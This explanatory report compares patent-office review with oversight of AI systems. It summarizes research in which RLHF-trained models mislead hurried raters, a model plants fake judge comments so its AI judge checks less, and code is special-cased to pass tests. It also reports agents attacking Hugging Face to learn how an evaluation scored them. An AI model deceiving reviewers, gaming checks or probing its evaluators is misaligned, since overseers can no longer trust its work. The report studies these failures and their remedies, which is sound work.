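
The study shows that applicants change what they ask for when they learn what would be valuable, and do so more often when they expect a lenient examiner. This doesn't prove that examiners made mistakes, because many of the late claims may be valid.

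### The defense of continuations

Inventors often do not know at filing which version of an invention will matter. The most useful dose or form of a drug may become clear only near the end of years of development. Continuations then let the inventor publish early and write precise claims later. They also save the office from examining claims that turn out to be worthless.

Biotechnology groups and research institutes made similar arguments when the patent office tried to limit the practice. Small firms can use a first patent to attract investors and later adjust its scope to suit a licensee. Drug companies pointed out that examiners sometimes ask for data that did not exist at filing. An applicant may also learn of new prior art, or a court may change the law.

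Righi and colleagues found some support for this. Biotechnology had the most continuing applications per original filing, and inventions that relied on science led to more of them. But small firms were less likely than large ones to file continuations or divisionals. They made more use of continuations-in-part, which let an applicant add new material to the specification, though claims to that material get a later date. Companies that earn money by asserting their own patents filed more continuations. Small firms are therefore not the typical users of the practice, though it may still be vital to those that use it.

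### Attempts to limit the practice

In 2006 the patent office proposed limits on repeat filings, and in August 2007 it issued final rules. Applicants could file two continuations and one request for continued examination without giving a reason. To file more, they had to show why they could not have submitted the new material earlier. The rules still allowed four rounds without a reason, enough for a 59 percent chance of success in the example above.

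The inventor Triantafyllos Tafas and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued. A federal court in Virginia blocked the rules the day before they were due to take effect, and in 2008 it held that the office had no power to make them. In 2009 a Federal Circuit panel upheld the limit on requests for continued examination but rejected the one on continuations, because the patent statute entitles an application that meets its conditions to the earlier filing date. The full court set that decision aside to rehear the case, but the office withdrew the rules before the rehearing, so the courts never settled whether it may cap requests for continued examination.

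In January 2025 the office turned to fees, adding a surcharge of $2,700 for a continuation filed more than six years after the original date and $4,000 after nine years. Righi and Simcoe put the normal cost of a continuation at about $6,500, so the surcharge adds roughly 40 to 60 percent. That could discourage very long chains, but it will do less about claims aimed at standards. Original applications peaked a year before a standard was published and continuations peaked two to three years after, which suggests that many continuations were filed within six years of the original.

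The higher fees for requests for continued examination may have had more effect, at least for a time. Juristat found both the number of requests and their ratio to office actions fell in late 2025 and early 2026 to the lowest levels in its data. But Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests have since "ballooned", partly because the office has reduced its backlog of new applications.

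Both reports could be right if the rise came later. When examiners issue more first decisions, more final rejections follow months later, and then more requests. That might also help explain the longer waits that GAO found. USPTO's *rce outreach*, a request for public advice, described an earlier backlog of more than 90,000 such cases, which was taking resources away from new applications.

### Retries by AI systems

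A developer can have an AI system produce one answer after another until a reviewer accepts one. If the reviewer wrongly accepts 2 percent of bad answers, a system that cannot do the task has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer accepted in 100 independent attempts. A reviewer who sees only the latest version cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

Retrying can also help, because a new answer may be correct. Suppose a system gets a hard task right on 10 percent of its attempts, and the reviewer accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, the reviewer accepts 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones per 100 tasks. With up to ten attempts, the reviewer accepts about 32 correct answers and 64 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong in both cases, so measuring their accuracy would reveal no change. But the developer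 would be using more than three times as many wrong answers, and the additional ones would be on tasks where the system would otherwise have reported failure.

An AI system can also rewrite its answer after learning what the reviewer checks, much as patent applicants rewrite claims after reading a technical standard. Suppose a system says its code handles every valid date, and the reviewer finds that it fails on February 29. The system could fix the calendar logic or add a special case for that one date, and either version would pass the same test next time. In research, a system could see the result of an experiment and then claim to have predicted it.

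### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to remember earlier rejections. If the reviewer always recognizes a flaw they have already found, resubmitting the same flawed work gains nothing, and the false acceptance rate in the first example stays at 20 percent. Patent examiners have the full file but lose some of this benefit when years pass between rounds. Foley & Lardner's *Delaying Examination of Continuing Applications Could Sabotage USPTO Goals* similarly says that a rumored plan to put continuations further back in the queue would make examination less efficient. A developer can easily keep a complete log of attempts, but the log also preserves mistaken rejections, so someone should occasionally judge a rejected answer without seeing its history.

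Charging for retries discourages applicants who expect to gain little. With a 20 percent chance of success, a $2,860 request is worth filing for any patent worth more than $14,300, before lawyers' fees. Applicants seeking the most valuable bad patents will therefore keep trying. A developer could reduce an AI system's reward for each rejected attempt during training, but if the penalty is too large, the system may learn to avoid hard tasks or hide its failures.

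Limiting attempts works regardless of how much the applicant has to gain. In the table above, two attempts look like a reasonable limit because the second rescues so many valid applications. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same attempt. An applicant can relabel a continuation as a divisional, and an AI system could split a rejected change into several smaller ones. Limits also change what people file. Righi and Simcoe warn that tighter rules could lead applicants to begin with many vague claims.

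Deadlines for filing have similar problems. Unified Patents' *Improving Patent Quality by Changing the USPTO’s RCE and Continuation Practices* recommends borrowing from European practice, including a 24-month limit on filing divisionals. The European office introduced that limit in 2010 and dropped it in 2014. Such a deadline gives applicants a reason to file early just in case.

These three remedies do little to stop an AI system from rewriting its answer to fit the test. To address this, the developer can have the system record its assertion, and what would prove it wrong, before it sees any results. Enforcing that record strictly would stop the system from correcting honest mistakes. The continuation-in-part is a better model because it allows new material but doesn't give it the original filing date. A developer could accept a revised answer but treat it as new, and test it with checks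 the system has not seen.

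## Where AI systems differ from patent applicants

The comparison with patents assumes that AI systems adapt to their reviewers as applicants do. Experiments on AI models show that they can, though the best-known one has serious flaws.

### Models that learn to persuade hurried people

Developers often train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the first clear experiment on how this training affects reviewers who are short of time.

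In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Training on the raters' votes would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For reading, they trained one model to predict general preferences between chatbot answers and another to predict judgements on this task. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

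Real accuracy hardly improved, but raters approved more answers and made more mistakes.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

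The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters judging programs put slightly more effort into the trained model's work, spending 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

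The results of the reading experiments are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that awarded the scores never saw the passages. They reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference.

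In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original team argued that hurried people cannot check long articles either. That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the scorer, but not from the model answering the question. The critics did not repeat the human study. They found smaller problems in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if these explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence, but it comes from only ten raters and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

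The dispute narrows the finding. Models seem most likely to learn to persuade when correct answers earn no extra reward, as happens when a reviewer has no time to look at the evidence.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, but also made the model use more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified assertions and statements that are true but misleading. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained a model to sell products to simulated customers. Real people then preferred its descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. Persuasion learned on an artificial audience can therefore carry over to people, though the effect was modest and preferring a description is not an error.

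### Models trained against AI judges

A developer can also have an AI model do the rating. Researchers can then have that model rate answers to mathematics problems without seeing the correct ones, and measure exactly how often it accepts a wrong answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the approval of a weaker model that acted as its judge. After an early improvement, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The trained model began to use authoritative language and to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, which appeared in about 90 percent of its answers by 30 percent of the way through training. The judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge never changed. A schedule sets a patent examiner's hours, but here the model under review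 caused its reviewer to do less work. Adding an opponent to criticize the answers reduced the problem.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own judgements of their answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The models had to answer without much reasoning, which kept their accuracy near 20 percent. Training raised the share of answers approved from 72 to 94 percent but did not change accuracy, so about 74 of every 94 approved answers were wrong. With a different model, approval rose in only three of five runs.

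Zhou also found a simple defense. The judge accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only about 1 percent when it had to write down its own answer first. Writing an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made the weakest judge worse.

The more often a model is right, the less it can gain by fooling the judge. If it answers 84 percent of questions correctly, approval can exceed accuracy by at most 16 points, and Zhou observed a gap of about 9 points in that case. Oversight is therefore most at risk on tasks at the edge of a system's ability.

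AI systems may also try to learn about their reviewers while they work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them rather than stealing the answers. Patent lawyers also learn about their reviewers, but lawfully, by buying data on individual examiners.

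### Selection without intent

A patent applicant who hides a damaging document does so deliberately, but training can make a model mislead reviewers without any decision to do so. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers happen to use a misleading phrase, and reviewers accept 60 percent of those answers but only 40 percent of the others. If each round of training teaches the model to reproduce the mix of accepted answers, the phrase appears in 46 percent of answers after five rounds and 86 percent after ten.

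This makes oversight harder in one respect, because rules and tools aimed at deliberate deception may miss the problem. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that such a failure shows only that the detector did not transfer to a new case. The model might still contain some internal sign that an answer is made up.

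Oversight is easier in another respect, because a developer can choose what to reward, while applicants want the patent whatever the office does. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflated approval disappeared and accuracy rose by about three points. Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers, but training it on the judge's approval still raised its accuracy to roughly the usual peak. A developer who wants candor should therefore focus more on whether candid answers are rewarded more than on instructing the model to be candid.

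### Outputs that cost almost nothing

A patent application costs the applicant thousands of dollars, which discourages hopeless ones. An AI system can produce another answer for almost nothing, and choosing among many answers can fool a judge even without training the system. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each coding problem and picked the one the judge rated highest. With one program per problem, the share the judge approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. With 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

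A high volume of outputs also reduces the time available to review each one. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each output can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If the system produces 4,800 in that day, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on 1 percent of them or six seconds on each.

An AI developer controls how many outputs reviewers receive, whereas the patent office must examine every application that meets the filing requirements. Reviewers' errors are also much easier to measure because AI outputs are quick to generate. A developer can generate 1,000 answers to problems with known solutions, mix them into the ordinary work and count how many wrong ones the reviewers accept. The patent office has no comparable figure after decades of examination.

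### Copies that share their errors

Patent applications come from many inventors and lawyers, whose mistakes differ. Copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistake wherever the same problem comes up, and even different models make similar mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

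*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three AI models that forecast events and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three AI models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

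Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. An AI judge may therefore miss the flaws the model under review is most likely to produce. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree before accepting an answer. After training, the panel still accepted 55 to 65 percent of wrong answers, depending on how many runs are included.

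An advantage of shared errors is that finding a flaw in one copy's work gives reviewers a reason to check the same point in every other copy's work, whereas a flaw in one patent reveals little about unrelated patents. The developer may also be able to fix all the copies with a single update.

### Penalties and reputation

An applicant who deceives the patent office can lose the patent, and a patent lawyer can lose clients. An AI system has no money or license to lose. During training, a lower reward changes the model directly, which is more reliable than deterring a lawyer with the threat of a rare lawsuit. After release, a penalty works only if someone uses it to change the system or its permissions. Fines and liability then have to fall on the developer, because it has something to lose.

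Patent applicants overload examiners with documents, seemingly because of the duty of candor, and a badly designed penalty could have a similar effect on AI systems. If a developer penalizes missing warnings but not needless ones, the system will probably give answers so full of warnings that reviewers stop reading them.

Reputation could work better for AI systems than for lawyers, because one system can build up a very large record. If thorough reviews of 3,000 randomly chosen outputs find no flaws, the true flaw rate is probably below 0.1 percent. But that record covers only one version of the system on one kind of work. It may not predict how an updated version will behave, or how the same version will behave when it detects that an action is unusually important.

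### Retraining, questioning and inspection

A developer can give an AI system the same task 100 times, tell it in half the runs that the review will be short, and compare the results. This would separate adaptation to the reviewer from ordinary variation. Patent records seldom allow this, because the patent office cannot rerun an application to see what the same lawyer would have written for a stricter examiner.

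Developers can also mix reliable checks into training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model trained on an AI evaluator's approval improved at first, but then its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Including questions with known answers prevented this, even when they made up only 1 percent of the total. Patent examiners have no equivalent, because nobody can add applications with known answers to a law firm's work and use the results to adjust the firm's habits.

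This approach is limited because known answers are easiest to get for problems that people can already solve, and a model might behave differently on harder ones. Asking the model to explain itself is useful, but the explanation can itself be a means of persuasion, as in Wen's reading task, where the trained model invented more convincing evidence. If a developer trains on every available check, none is left to show whether the training worked. Zhou avoided this by keeping the correct answers out of training and using them only to audit the judge.

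### Outputs that carry their own proof

For some AI outputs, the reviewer's time hardly matters. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. It is 17 million lines long, and reading it at ten seconds a line for 2,000 hours a year would take about 24 years. But it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

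The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accept the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files that also found no errors.

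Only the first of the four depended mainly on expert judgement, and experts had already vetted the statement as part of Lean's shared mathematics library. The amount of human work therefore depended on the length of the statement, not the length of the proof. The method also suits other major results. OpenAI formulated its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

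A certificate does not explain why a proof works. Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers with help from AI, but its 265-page draft still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. A human-readable proof can explain its reasoning but comes with no guarantee that it is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis on the day of Alpöge's release, and readers using AI reported problems within hours.

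Patents have no equivalent of a Lean proof, which a computer can check. A rejection for lack of novelty comes closest, because anyone can compare the earlier document with the claim. Most AI outputs are easier to check than a patent but harder to check than a Lean proof.

| AI output | What a computer can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a formal statement | Every step | Whether the statement means what people intended |
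| Code | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover everything that matters |
| Answer with citations | Whether the sources exist | Whether they support the answer |
| Research plan or policy advice | Isolated facts and calculations | Nearly everything else |

Code can look as easy to check as a proof when it isn't. The faulty programs in Wen's experiment passed the raters' tests, and a system can also get a passing score by cheating. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks lasting 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to a July 2026 article in eWEEK, a technology news site.

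An available check doesn't help if nobody runs it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that training on human preferences skips the labor-intensive step of checking sources, so an answer that only looks well sourced can earn the same reward as a well-sourced one.

### Errors and disagreements

Patentability is a legal standard, and careful experts often disagree about how to apply it. Two examiners with unlimited time might still differ on whether a technician would have combined the ideas in two old documents, so some patent "errors" are disagreements. This matters most for estimates of how many patents are invalid. It matters less for the promotion studies, because a disputed standard should affect an examiner's decisions both before and after a promotion.

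Some AI outputs, such as answers to mathematics problems, can be checked against an undisputed correct answer. In Wen's reading task, the answer counted as correct was the one chosen by three to five people without a time limit, which is a reasonable standard but a less certain one. Whether a research direction is promising, or how much risk is acceptable in policy advice, may be as open to dispute as whether an invention is obvious. In such cases, a model trained on one group's approval will tend to learn that group's side of the dispute.

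Agreement among reviewers is also poor evidence that they are right. In Wen's experiment, the raters' judgements of programs correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the programs worked. Hurried reviewers probably agree partly because they take the same shortcuts.

A developer can estimate how much reviewer disagreement comes from haste by having two people review some of the same outputs without a time limit. Suppose two thorough reviewers disagree on 10 of 100 outputs, while a hurried reviewer disagrees with a thorough one on 25. Haste then accounts for roughly 15 of the 25 disagreements. More review time could remove those 15, but resolving the other 10 would require a clearer standard.

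## Challenges to patents by rival companies

In ordinary examination, the examiner hears only from the applicant, who gains nothing by pointing out flaws. A rival company has a reason to look for them, because it may have to pay to license the patent or drop a product. It may also know of old products and obscure papers that an examiner would not find in 20 hours. Patent law lets rivals participate before or after a patent is granted, but under very different rules.

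### Who can challenge a patent, and how

| Procedure | Who and when | Typical cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party submission (US) | Anyone, until six months after publication or the first rejection, whichever is later, and always before allowance | Free for up to three documents | The examiner, during ordinary examination |
| Opposition (Europe) | Anyone but the owner, within nine months of grant | Official fee under €1,000, plus lawyers | Three examiners, at least two of them new to the case |
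| Post-grant review (US) | Anyone but the owner, within nine months of grant | About $350,000 through the hearing | Three administrative patent judges |
| Inter partes review (US) | Anyone but the owner, after those nine months and within a year of being sued | About $350,000 through the hearing | Three administrative patent judges |

In a third-party submission, an outsider sends documents with a short note on why each one matters, then takes no further part. The outsider cannot reply if the applicant argues with the examiner about the documents. In a European opposition, the opponent takes part until the end and can argue at a hearing. A standard opposition takes 19.1 months on average, according to the European Patent Office.

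Both kinds of US review take place before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the patent office, and both have two stages. In an inter partes review, the office first decides whether the challenger is reasonably likely to defeat at least one claim. If so, three judges normally have a year to hear both sides and rule. The challenger must show that a claim is more likely than not unpatentable, a lower standard than in court. But the challenger may cite only earlier patents and printed publications, so an old product that nobody wrote about does not count.

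The patent office estimates that a challenger spends 120 hours on a petition for inter partes review, six times the 20 hours an examiner gets for the whole application, according to the Federal Register's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025). The estimate is probably too low. At the office's rate of $447 an hour, 120 hours cost about $54,000, but lawyers in a 2023 survey put the median cost up to filing at $150,000 for electrical and computer patents, according to C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a presentation by a group that campaigns for strong patent rights. The $350,000 in the table comes from the same survey, which had fewer than 30 answers for each stage. The panel of three judges also has more time than the examiner, since it would put in 60 hours even if each judge spent only 20.

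### The Peer-to-Patent experiment

In 2007, New York Law School and the US patent office began a trial called Peer-to-Patent, in which volunteers acted as the opponents. The project posted patent applications, mostly for software, online. Volunteers discussed them, submitted prior art and voted on it, and the examiner received the ten best documents. Applicants had to agree to take part, and in return the office examined their applications sooner.

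By the project's own count, more than 2,000 people registered in the first year. They submitted 173 documents on 40 applications, so fewer than one volunteer in ten supplied any. But examiners relied on these documents in 9 of the first 23 office actions. At about four documents per application, they used at least 9 of roughly 100, compared with about 2 percent of applicants' listed patents in the citation study described earlier. The sample is small, and applicants with something to hide were unlikely to take part.

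The patent office ran Peer-to-Patent as a temporary pilot. The first round stopped taking applications in 2009, and the second ended in September 2011. That month Congress passed the America Invents Act, which allowed anyone to submit prior art on any application but did not set up a community of volunteers to write the submissions. Enough volunteers would have been hard to find. The pilot's first year had 50 registered volunteers for every application reviewed, and at that ratio a year of current US filings would need 26 million.

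### How challenges end

According to Wilson Gunn's *Patent Oppositions at the European Patent Office*, rivals rarely oppose more than about 5 percent of European patents. Of the opposed patents decided in 2023, the office revoked 38 percent, narrowed about 32 percent and left the other 30 percent unchanged. At those rates, if rivals oppose 50 of every 1,000 granted patents, the office revokes about 19 and narrows about 16. Revocation was less common in 2017, when 73 percent of 4,070 decisions upheld the patent in some form, according to Carlick's *Testing the waters* (2018).

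In the United States, the patent office began a review in 752 of its 1,127 decisions in fiscal year 2023, or 67 percent. The share was 68 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. The table gives the final outcomes from the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025) and *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). These outcomes include a small number of post-grant reviews.

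| Outcome | Fiscal year 2025 (1,470 petitions) | October 2025 to March 2026 (875 petitions) |
|---|---|---|
| Office refused to begin a review | 44% | 52% |
| Parties settled | 25% | 13% |
| All decided claims unpatentable | 17% | 17% |
| Some claims unpatentable | 5% | 5% |
| All decided claims upheld | 4% | 6% |
| Dismissed, or owner conceded | 5% | 7% |

The success rate of these challenges depends on which petitions are counted, so advocates on both sides can cite a figure that favors them. In fiscal year 2025, challengers won completely in 17 percent of all closed petitions, but in 65 percent of the 387 that reached a final decision. The 65 percent figure excludes petitions that the office refused and cases that settled. The 17 percent figure counts refusals as losses, although nearly half of them were for reasons other than the merits.

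European owners are also more likely than US owners to keep a patent in narrower form. US owners can propose substitute claims during a review, but by January 2026 the judges had accepted only 693 of 4,438, or 16 percent, according to Mondaq's *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions* (2026).

### Which patents attract a challenge

None of these percentages estimates how many patents are bad, because rivals challenge few patents and choose them mainly by the money at stake. The petitions that closed in fiscal year 2025 concerned 1,234 patents, about one for every 300 that the office grants in a year. Mewburn Ellis' *Most Opposed Patents of 2025* finds that medicines consistently dominate the European list, with patents on the heart drug Entresto and the diabetes drug Jardiance at the top. In the US, a 2016 study found that more than 80 percent of reviews ran alongside a lawsuit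 in which the challenger also disputed the patent.

Rivals also choose which patents to challenge by their chance of winning, since few companies would spend $350,000 without a document that seemed likely to defeat the patent. This makes challenged patents look worse than average. Their commercial value may have the opposite effect, if owners take more care over the applications that matter most to them. As with patents that reach court, nobody knows which effect is larger.

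A successful challenge shows what the examiner missed in that patent. In the patent office study described earlier, 93 percent of the findings against patents relied on at least one document the examiner did not have, so opponents usually succeeded with the help of new evidence.

### Why nobody files

As with lawsuits, a company that defeats a patent at the Board also frees its competitors from it, but pays for the challenge alone. If the challenge fails, the loss binds only the challenger and companies connected to it. Suppose a patent will cost each of five rivals $400,000 in royalties, and a $350,000 challenge has a 65 percent chance of success. On average, the challenge would save each company $260,000, which is $90,000 less than it costs, but would save the five together $1.3 million. Unless they share the cost, each has a reason to wait for another to file. Some companies share it by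 paying for membership in Unified Patents, which challenges patents itself.

Even when a rival does challenge a patent, the owner can end the challenge by settling. Suppose one rival faces $2 million in royalties and the other four still face $400,000 each. If the large rival files a challenge, the owner has a 65 percent chance of losing all $3.6 million. If the owner lets that rival use the invention for free, the owner keeps $1.6 million for certain, compared with an expected $1.26 million from fighting. The rival saves $2 million instead of an expected $1.3 million, before legal costs. The other four keep paying royalties on a patent that the challenge would probably have invalidated.

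Between 26 and 32 percent of Board proceedings ended in settlement in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025, with 402 settlements in 2023. The parties may have settled many of these cases simply to save legal fees. The judges can finish a case after the parties settle, and the European office can continue an opposition after the opponent withdraws, but then nobody is left to argue against the patent.

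Early challenges are even rarer. IPWatchdog's *Stewart Says USPTO Wants Early Validity Challenges, Not Late IPRs* (2025) reports that rivals seldom use third-party submissions or post-grant review and prefer to wait for a lawsuit. Waiting makes sense if, as Lemley estimated, at most 2 percent of patents ever lead to a lawsuit.

A reader who commented on the article, apparently a patent lawyer, gave another reason. If a rival sends its best document to the examiner, the applicant can rewrite the claims to avoid it and still cover the rival's product, leaving the rival with "no more dry powder" for a later challenge. The reader suggested barring the owner from enforcing a claim, or an amended version of it, against whoever supplied the document that defeated it. This is one anonymous opinion, but the proposal addresses the right problem, because a rival that submits a document currently strengthens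 a patent it may later have to fight.

### The US limits since 2025

The patent office has made reviews much harder to get. In February 2025, Coke Morgan Stewart, then the acting director, withdrew guidance that had limited the office's power to refuse petitions for reasons other than their merits. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026) reports that in March, Stewart took over these discretionary decisions and added grounds for refusal, including the parties' "settled expectations" when a patent has been in force for a long time. *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges* (2026) reports that in October, the director also took over the decision on a petition's merits, which had belonged to the three judges who would later hear the case.

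Challengers reacted quickly by filing fewer petitions. They filed 1,079 between October 2024 and June 2025, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 25 Q3 Outcome Roundup* (2025), and 395 in the same months a year later, a fall of 63 percent. USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026) shows that the office began a review in only 38 percent of its 823 decisions in the later period.

*Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Director John Squires returned the decision on the merits to the judges, effective November 16, 2026. That may change little, because most refusals come at the discretionary stage. From October 2025 to June 2026, the office refused 407 of 681 petitions at that stage. It considered 416 petitions on the merits and accepted 314. Even if it had accepted all 416, the overall acceptance rate would have been only 51 percent.

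A rule the office proposed in October 2025 would go further, barring a review if the claims had already survived a challenge in court or at the office, or if a court was likely to rule first. Challengers would also have to give up all novelty and obviousness arguments everywhere else. The director could make exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. The rule was not yet final in October 2026, when Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* reported dozens of White House meetings with supporters and opponents.

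The office's main argument is that repeated challenges can defeat a patent most experts would uphold. If 70 percent of experts would uphold a patent, it has only a 49 percent chance of surviving two reviews. This is the problem of repeat filings in reverse, with the challenger trying again until someone agrees. The concern is real, since 35 percent of petitions target a patent that an earlier petition had already challenged. C4IP adds that three defenses at the median cost would take about $1 million from an owner who might have only one patent. But the 49 percent assumes that the second panel decides independently of the first. The panels should usually agree when a challenger brings the same documents again, and the review is meant to allow a different result when a new challenger brings a better document.

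Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the rule would protect bad patents. If a claim survived one challenge, even a company that took no part in that challenge would be barred from bringing another, so a patent owner could benefit from facing a weak opponent first. The office replies that any accused company can still go to court. But courts apply the stricter standard of proof, so a challenger might lose there with a document that would have been enough to win at the Board.

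The proposed promise to drop other arguments has a similar drawback. The Board cannot consider an old product as evidence, yet a challenger would have to give up that evidence in court to get a review. The office says challengers often use products to repeat arguments already in print. That is a good reason to bar duplicate arguments, but the promise would also cover products that no publication describes.

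The limits seem to have freed judges for other work. The wait for applicants appealing an examiner's rejection fell from about 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Faster appeals help correct false rejections, but fewer reviews leave more false grants in place.

Stewart wanted challengers to come forward earlier, and said that patents in force for 10 to 15 years might not be the best ones to review. So far, challengers have not moved to post-grant review. Petitions for it fell from 45 to 40 between the two nine-month periods, while petitions for inter partes review fell from 1,034 to 355. Some challengers have asked an examiner to reexamine the patent instead. Law360's *USPTO Clamping Down Reexam Bids After IPR Denials* reports that the office rejected one such request because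 it reused arguments from a refused petition. Anyone can still make third-party submissions, but these go to examiners, many of whom have had less time per application since October 2025.

### When an opponent helped

The record suggests that an opponent is most useful when it has a motive to find flaws, access to evidence, and a judge with more time than the examiner had. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each one matters is uncertain. Companies facing a lawsuit spend hundreds of hours looking for prior art, while most Peer-to-Patent volunteers submitted nothing. Evidence may matter even more than motive. An opponent who could only comment on the examiner's file would have lost most of the cases that challengers won at the Board, because those cases depended on new documents.

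Giving judges more time does not settle every dispute. About 60 percent of two-sided European appeals succeed at least in part, according to Reddie & Grose's *EPO Board of Appeal Activity* (2026). WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which the US patent office threw out its own judges' decision against an Express Mobile patent because they had not clearly explained why they disagreed with a court that heard much the same evidence.

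An AI developer can make up for a lack of challengers more easily than the patent office can, because it can pay for a challenge to every output, or to a random sample, without waiting for a rival to find one worthwhile. It still has to reward the challenger for flaws that turn out to be real, and avoid rewards that let both sides gain by colluding. The challenger also needs to be able to run the code, open the sources and search for new ones.

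## Debate between AI systems before a time-limited judge

In debate, a second AI system, often a copy of the first, challenges the first one's answer. The challenger tries to show the judge a flaw that the judge would not have had time to find.

### Narrowing a question to one point

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the basic protocol in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains both systems to win this zero-sum game. After training, the developer can use the opening answers without holding a debate.

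The judge has little to decide because the debate follows a single line of argument. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough. Neither side lists everything there is to know about the two places, and a side that switches to a new answer loses.

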